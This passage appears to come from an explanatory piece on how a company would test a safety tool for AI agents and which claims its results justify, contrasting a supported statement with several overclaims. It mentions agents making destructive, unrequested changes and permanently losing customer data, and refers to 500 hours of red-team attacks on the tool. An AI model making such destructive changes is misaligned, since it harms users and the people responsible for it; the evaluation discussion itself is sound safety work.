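One test of either kind would not settle the argument, because an agent that handles orders is far less capable than one that runs the whole business. The engineers should repeat the substitution with increasingly autonomous agents, making a new prediction each time. If the results keep matching the predictions, that would support using safe tools as a route to safe advanced AI. If the results fall further short as autonomy increases, that would be evidence against this route, even if the tools remained excellent at their own jobs.

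### What the company could say

Suppose that everything goes well. The new version passes the company's test and the outsiders' repeat, the release sets off no alarm, and the agent's failures fall from 220 to 22. The evidence would permit this sentence:

> "Version 2 makes destructive, unrequested changes at most one hundredth as often per task as version 1, and its completion rate is at most one percentage point lower. Both results apply when nobody is attacking the tool and requests come in the same proportions as our customers' requests in 2026. They are based on a test that would wrongly support a hundredfold reduction no more than one time in twenty."

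It would not permit any of these:

- "Version 2 is a hundred times less likely to lose your data permanently." The main test supports only about a 7.5-fold reduction in permanent losses.
- "Version 2 is a hundred times harder to attack." The 500 hours of attacks measured something else, and the old version never went through them.
- "Version 2 makes AI agents a hundred times safer." The one agent that the engineers tested became ten times safer.
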